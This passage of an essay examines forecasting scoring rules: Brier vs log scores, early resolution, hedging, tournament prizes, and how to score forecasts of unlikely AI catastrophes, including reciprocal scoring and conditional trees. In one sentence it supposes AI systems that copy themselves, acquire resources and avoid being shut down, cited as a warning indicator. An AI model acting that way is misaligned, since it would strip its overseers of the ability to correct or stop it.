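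Early resolution causes a worse problem. Sempere and Lawsen give an example in which an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, but the question stays open for the rest of the year. A forecaster reports f for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. The platform averages her daily Brier scores only until the question resolves.

If the event happens, the first two weeks are the whole record, and she scores (1 − f)². If it doesn't, they are only 2 of 52 weeks, and she scores (2/52)f². Her expected score is

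0.1 × (1 − f)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × f².

This is lowest at f = 74%, where it is 0.026, compared with 0.081 for honestly reporting 10%. The distortion grows as the early period becomes a smaller share of the question's full length. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is about 88%.

The mistake is to let the outcome decide how much the early forecasts count. Squaring the errors isn't the cause, since the best report would still be 74% if the platform averaged log scores in the same way.

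Metaculus avoids this by averaging over the planned life of the question and counting the days after an early resolution as zeros. The first two weeks then count for 2/52 of the score whether or not the event happens, so forecasters do best by reporting honestly. But good forecasts can earn very few points. Someone who said 90% for those two weeks and was right would get 3 points instead of 85. The Metaculus FAQ has an entry about these low scores.

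Sempere and Lawsen proposed the same correction for Good Judgment Open. Good Judgment told them it already knew about the flaw and used a proper rule on its private platform for superforecasters. It had also raised the issue during the US government tournament in which its forecasters became known, but the other participants voted against a change. This account of the public site dates from 2021, so the site's rules may have changed since.

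The evidence that forecasters exploited the flaw is thin. Sempere and Lawsen give one example, a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's forecast started higher than seemed reasonable. They don't think people did this deliberately. Forecasters may have learned from their scores that starting high worked.

### Hedging

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report gives the best expected score, but a forecaster may also want to avoid an embarrassing miss. Suppose she believes an event has a 1% chance but reports 3%. Under the log score, this raises her expected penalty by 0.009 but lowers her penalty by 1.10 if the event happens. Under the Brier score, the corresponding changes are 0.0004 and 0.039.

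The log score looks much more likely to encourage this, but part of the difference comes from its larger scale. If each further point of log penalty hurts her about 2.7 times as much as the one before, her best report has odds equal to the square root of the odds she believes, so she reports 9.1% when she believes 1%. Multiplying the Brier score by 2.77 makes the comparison fair, because a 50% forecast then gets the same penalty under both rules. With the same dislike of losses, her best report under the rescaled Brier score is 9.0%.

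At lower probabilities, the two rules reward different reports. If she believes 0.1%, her best report is 3.1% under the log score and 1.5% under the rescaled Brier score. As her belief falls, the loss she would take if the event happened keeps growing under the log score but is already close to its maximum under the Brier score. For very unlikely events, the log score punishes low forecasts more if the events happen, but it also gives nervous forecasters more reason to exaggerate the probability.

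Paying a forecaster in lottery tickets for a fixed prize keeps her attitude to risk from affecting her forecasts. If her chance of winning is 1 minus her Brier score, she maximizes it by reporting honestly. She either wins the prize or doesn't, so whatever her attitude to risk, she does best by making a win as likely as possible.

This requires a score with a limited range, since a chance of winning can't fall below zero. The Brier score already has one, but the log score needs clipping. If forecasts are clipped to between 0.1% and 99.9%, the log penalty can't exceed 6.91, so the chance of winning could be 1 minus the penalty divided by 6.91. Someone who reports 3% when the right figure is 1% then lowers her chance of winning by about 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.04 under the Brier version. Both rules reward honesty, but neither gives her much reason to spend time working out which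 number is right.

### Prizes for the top forecasters

Prizes for the highest ranks usually push forecasters toward bold forecasts. If only the top three win prizes, a forecaster needs an unusually good result to win one, and finishing last is no worse for her than finishing fourth, so the log score's heavy penalties don't deter her.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions about continuous quantities, scored by Metaculus's rule at the time. One contestant knew the true probability distribution for every question and competed against 30 less accurate forecasters. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported honestly, 16.2% when she distorted her forecast on one question, and 17.3% when she distorted her forecasts on two.

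The advantage of distorting a single forecast shrank considerably after about ten questions. But in a separate simulation with ten yes-or-no questions, scored by the Brier rule, the most successful strategy was to take the forecast closest to 50% and move it to 0% or 100% at random. Even unskilled forecasters reached the top five more often than skilled ones who reported honestly.

Metaculus now divides tournament prizes in proportion to each forecaster's squared total peer score, with nothing for a negative total. It calls this "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions, and the number of questions matters. Suppose a forecaster in a large tournament has 100 points with one question left. She thinks the event has a 10% chance, and everyone else says 5%. If she reports 10%, her expected squared total is about 10,900. If she reports 99.9%, she has a 10% chance of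 finishing with 399 points and otherwise wins nothing, but her expected squared total rises to about 16,000. If she already had 1,000 points, reporting 99.9% would cut her expected prize by about three quarters, and her best report would be 10.7%, close to her actual belief.

Awarding prizes by lottery would weaken the incentive to gamble if each forecaster's chance of winning rose in proportion to her score. Sempere and Lawsen warn that people may just copy the crowd if good forecasts earn few extra tickets, and that gambling becomes worthwhile again if good forecasts earn too many. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous, because a lottery can't remove the prestige of finishing first.

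Competition also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know, whatever the scoring rule. Eight of the top ten Metaculus forecasters in 2021 had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered, and one told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less because sharing their reasoning helped their rivals.

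## Scoring forecasts of unlikely AI catastrophes

Forecasters often put the chance of an AI catastrophe at a few percent or less, where the log and Brier scores differ most. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the log score for tournaments about threats to humanity's survival. Tetlock's earlier tournaments used the Brier score.

Karger and colleagues favor the log score mainly because it is more sensitive than the Brier score to differences between low probabilities. This suits extinction risks, because precautions against them can be worth taking even at very low probabilities. Karger and colleagues also like that a forecaster's log score never recovers if she calls something impossible and it happens. Selten considered this a defect, and in practice clipping removes this effect.

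### Punishing underestimates more

Some people would penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates, because underestimating an existential risk seems much worse than overestimating it. Karger and colleagues reply that skewed rules would confuse forecasters and damage researchers' credibility. They want a "methodological firewall" between accuracy and advocacy. Forecasters would report what they believe, and policymakers would decide which mistakes to fear most. If policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, Karger and colleagues think researchers should educate them instead of inflating the forecasts.

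A crude way to give catastrophes more weight in a tournament is to multiply a forecaster's penalty by ten whenever the catastrophe happens, but this encourages her to exaggerate the risk. If she believes the chance is 1%, she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting 9.2%, under either the Brier or the log score. Readers who don't know about the multiplier will take 9.2% for her real belief.

But a rule can punish underestimates more than overestimates and still be strictly proper, as MacKay's payment for earthquake forecasters does. Karger and colleagues describe proper rules as treating overestimates and underestimates symmetrically, which is true of the Brier score but not of the log score. They also favor the log score partly because it heavily penalizes the mistakes that people working on existential risk most want to avoid, so their choice already involves a judgment about whose losses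 count. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, give the log score as an example of a rule tailored to decision-makers' priorities.

The objection to asymmetric proper rules therefore has to rest on credibility and simplicity, which both matter. If people who fear AI design a new rule and it then favors forecasters who agree with them, skeptics will suspect them of rigging it. The log score is an established rule that nobody invented for this debate. Choosing it over MacKay's rule also makes little difference, since the two are nearly identical at low probabilities. If a catastrophe happens, a 1% forecast scores higher than a 0.1% forecast by 2.30 under the log score and 2.29 under MacKay's rule. If it doesn't, the 0.1% forecast scores about 0.009 higher under both.

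### The Olympiad forecast

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity and many shorter-term developments. One question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

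The table treats these as forecasts on a yes-or-no question about 2025. Lower penalties are better.

| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Experts (8.6%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, if it happens | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Log penalty, if it happens | 3.77 | 2.45 | 1.32 |
| Brier, if it doesn't | 0.0005 | 0.0074 | 0.0069 |
| Log penalty, if it doesn't | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.067 |

The choice of rule makes little difference here. The superforecasters trail by 11 times as much under the log score as under the Brier score, but they would also have led by nearly ten times as much if AI had failed. If both forecasts were repeated on further questions, the superforecasters would need 18 non-events to catch up under the Brier score and 20 under the log score. The choice mattered more in the 200-question example, where the probabilities were lower.

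However, the comparison is flawed because it uses 2025 as the cut-off only because AI won a gold medal that year, which always favors whoever forecast earlier dates. Participants forecast the year of the win, so the 2.3% and 8.6% must come from those forecasts. Someone certain that AI would win in 2023 would get a perfect score despite being two years off. The penalties in the table would be fair only if the organizers had fixed the 2025 deadline in advance. A fair score for the original forecasts would have to use the whole range of dates, as CRPS does.

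Experts also did better on three other AI benchmarks. Across all four results, they gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. But the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. For example, the experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50.

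The institute doesn't name the scoring rule used for these comparisons in its summary, so the penalties in the table illustrate the two rules and are not the tournament's scores. It reports that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and a short record of such questions makes anyone who expects nothing to happen look more accurate than they are.

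### When nobody is left to score

Neither score separates low forecasts of an AI catastrophe by much when no catastrophe happens. A 0.1% forecast then beats a 1% forecast by only 0.009 under the natural log score and 0.0001 under the Brier score. The outcome is also weak evidence about which forecaster was right, favoring the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of 1.009 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 independent questions with the same pair of forecasts, all resolving no, and a question about the year 2100 resolves only once.

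If the catastrophe kills everyone, nobody remains to give or receive a score. A forecaster who cares only about her score in worlds where she survives will therefore consider only the penalty for a non-event. Under any strictly proper rule, this penalty rises with the probability she forecasts, so she does best by forecasting 0%. The log score's infinite penalty for a mistaken 0% doesn't deter her, because it applies only if everyone is dead.

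Unlike after extinction, most forecasters could still receive a score after a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. The tournament asked separately about extinction and about catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, from all causes. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%.

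How much this distorts a forecast depends on the chance, s, that the forecaster still receives her score after the event. If she believes the event has probability p, her best report under any strictly proper rule is

sp/(sp + 1 − p).

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and let s be the probability that her forecast would still be scored if the catastrophe happened. If s is 90%, she does best by reporting 0.90%, which is close to honest, but if s is 10%, her best report falls to 0.10%. Scoring requires the organizers and their records to survive as well as the forecaster, so a catastrophe that destroyed institutions could distort forecasts badly even if most people lived through it.

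A sponsor could in principle reward forecasts of human extinction by paying forecasters in advance. Suppose a forecaster who reports a probability f receives f − f²/2 now and must repay f if humanity survives to an agreed date. If she believes the probability of extinction is p, her expected gain, ignoring interest, is pf − f²/2, which is highest when f = p. If the amounts are multiplied by $1 million, a forecaster who believes and reports 1% receives $9,950 now and owes $10,000 if humanity survives, for an expected gain of $50. That is a small incentive, and the sponsor would have to collect the debt decades later.

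### Predicting other forecasters

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring as the main substitute, which grades forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. The organizers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams can get their scores within days, even on a question about 2100.

If each team expects the other to work hard on the question, its best guess about the other's answer should be close to its best guess about the truth. The organizers have to prevent collusion and shortcuts, such as both teams settling on a round number. Karger and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which forecasters who predicted each other's predictions were often as accurate as those who predicted the events directly.

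The method can't detect a misconception that both teams share, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. It also discourages forecasters from using evidence that others lack. Someone who believes the risk is 10%, but expects the other team's median to be 1%, scores best by reporting 1%. The choice between log and Brier also remains. If a team guesses 0.1% and the other team's median is 1%, someone has to decide whether to count the error as 0.9 percentage points or as a factor of ten.

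The 2022 tournament paid bonuses partly for predicting other participants' views, and the people who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. These results are weak evidence that the lower estimates are right. People tend to assume others think as they do, so anyone with unusual views will probably be bad at predicting the median, even if those views are correct.

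Expert panels still use a version of this method. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts about AI. One question asked what share of the panel would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid in 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The researchers first described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that no one will. The institute later corrected the wording.

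### Early indicators and conditional trees

Another approach is to score forecasts of events that would come before a catastrophe. These forecasts resolve sooner, and the usual scoring rules work on them. But the organizers have to guess which early events matter, and forecasters who predict those events well may not be much better at judging long-term risks. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

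In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger described a later project to find better indicators. It brought together 22 people, some of whom put the existential risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and others at about 0.1%. They spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected the best of these questions to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

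Both groups would be more worried if an independent evaluator concluded that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics said this would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance of happening by 2030. For those numbers to be consistent, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09% if it doesn't happen, which they considered 99% likely. Much of the disagreement was about timing. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of AI disasters, and the skeptics gave 30%.

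Conditional trees break an unlikely event into steps. In an example from Karger and colleagues, the first step is AI becoming strong at software engineering by 2030, the second is annual world economic growth exceeding 15% by 2045, and the third is AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each step can have a fairly ordinary probability even if the whole path is very unlikely. For example, if each of three steps has a 10% chance given the earlier ones, the whole path has a 0.1% chance.

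Karger and colleagues propose choosing questions by their "Evidence Ratio", which divides the gap between the average forecasts on two branches by the typical spread of forecasts within each branch. In their example, the chance of very fast growth is 45% if AI becomes strong at software engineering and 10% if it doesn't. If forecasts within each branch had a standard deviation of 10 points, the ratio would be about 3.5. The question of whether the Red Sox will win the World Series has a ratio of about zero, because the answer doesn't affect anyone's forecast of growth.

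The ratio measures what forecasters think is informative, so a shared mistake can make a useless question look informative. Errors also multiply across steps. If forecasters overestimate the probability of each of three steps by half, the final probability is about 3.4 times what it should be. Nobody can score forecasts that are conditional on an event that doesn't happen, or forecasts of the last step if it ends in extinction.

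### The size of the disaster

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about extreme events, has a more basic objection to forecasting tournaments. According to Tetlock and colleagues, he thinks that better forecasts of ordinary events are worth little if forecasters miss a 1-in-10,000 disaster, and that the usual measures of accuracy fail when a few extreme events cause most of the damage.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that kills over a million people, a 1% chance of one that kills over ten million, 0.1% for 100 million and 0.01% for a billion. If a forecaster is right about the first two and reports 0% for the others, her expected Brier loss is only about 0.000001 higher than if she had reported the true probabilities. Yet if the probabilities fall smoothly between those sizes, she has ignored about half of the expected deaths. The log score would penalize her zeros, but it can't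 make up for missing questions. If the only question is whether a disaster will kill over a million people, each rule gives a forecast the same score whether two million or two billion die.

Tetlock and colleagues reply that their tournaments were never meant to measure such risks. The organizers chose questions whose probability seemed to lie between 10% and 90%. They concede that their methods may stop improving forecasts as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point. For extreme risks, they recommend asking forecasters for a full probability distribution over outcomes and scoring it with a rule such as the log score.

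They also argue that Taleb can't avoid probabilities. Society can't afford precautions against every disaster someone can imagine, so it has to judge which are too unlikely to worry about. This seems right, but it doesn't show that tournaments can supply good probabilities for extreme events.

On many questions, Murphy and colleagues ask experts for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, but they don't ask for extreme percentiles. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030 and gave 9% as the 25th percentile. Two experts with identical answers could still disagree a hundredfold about the probability of a 1-in-1,000 outcome. By June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel was also forecasting when AI would match human abilities in general, how long a task AI systems could complete,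 and how much AI would affect society by 2040.

### The wording of the question

Even a well-chosen question may not produce a meaningful answer when the probability is tiny. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

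No plausible effect of the scoring rule is nearly this large. In the earlier example of a forecaster who dislikes losses and believes an event has a 0.1% chance, switching rules changed her best report by only a factor of two.

The examples may have influenced people as much as the "1 in X" format did. We also may not learn much about experienced forecasters from a survey of the public. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect among experts, who had mostly formed views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. But an effect a thousand times smaller would still be a factor of 750. Karger said in the 2024 interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".
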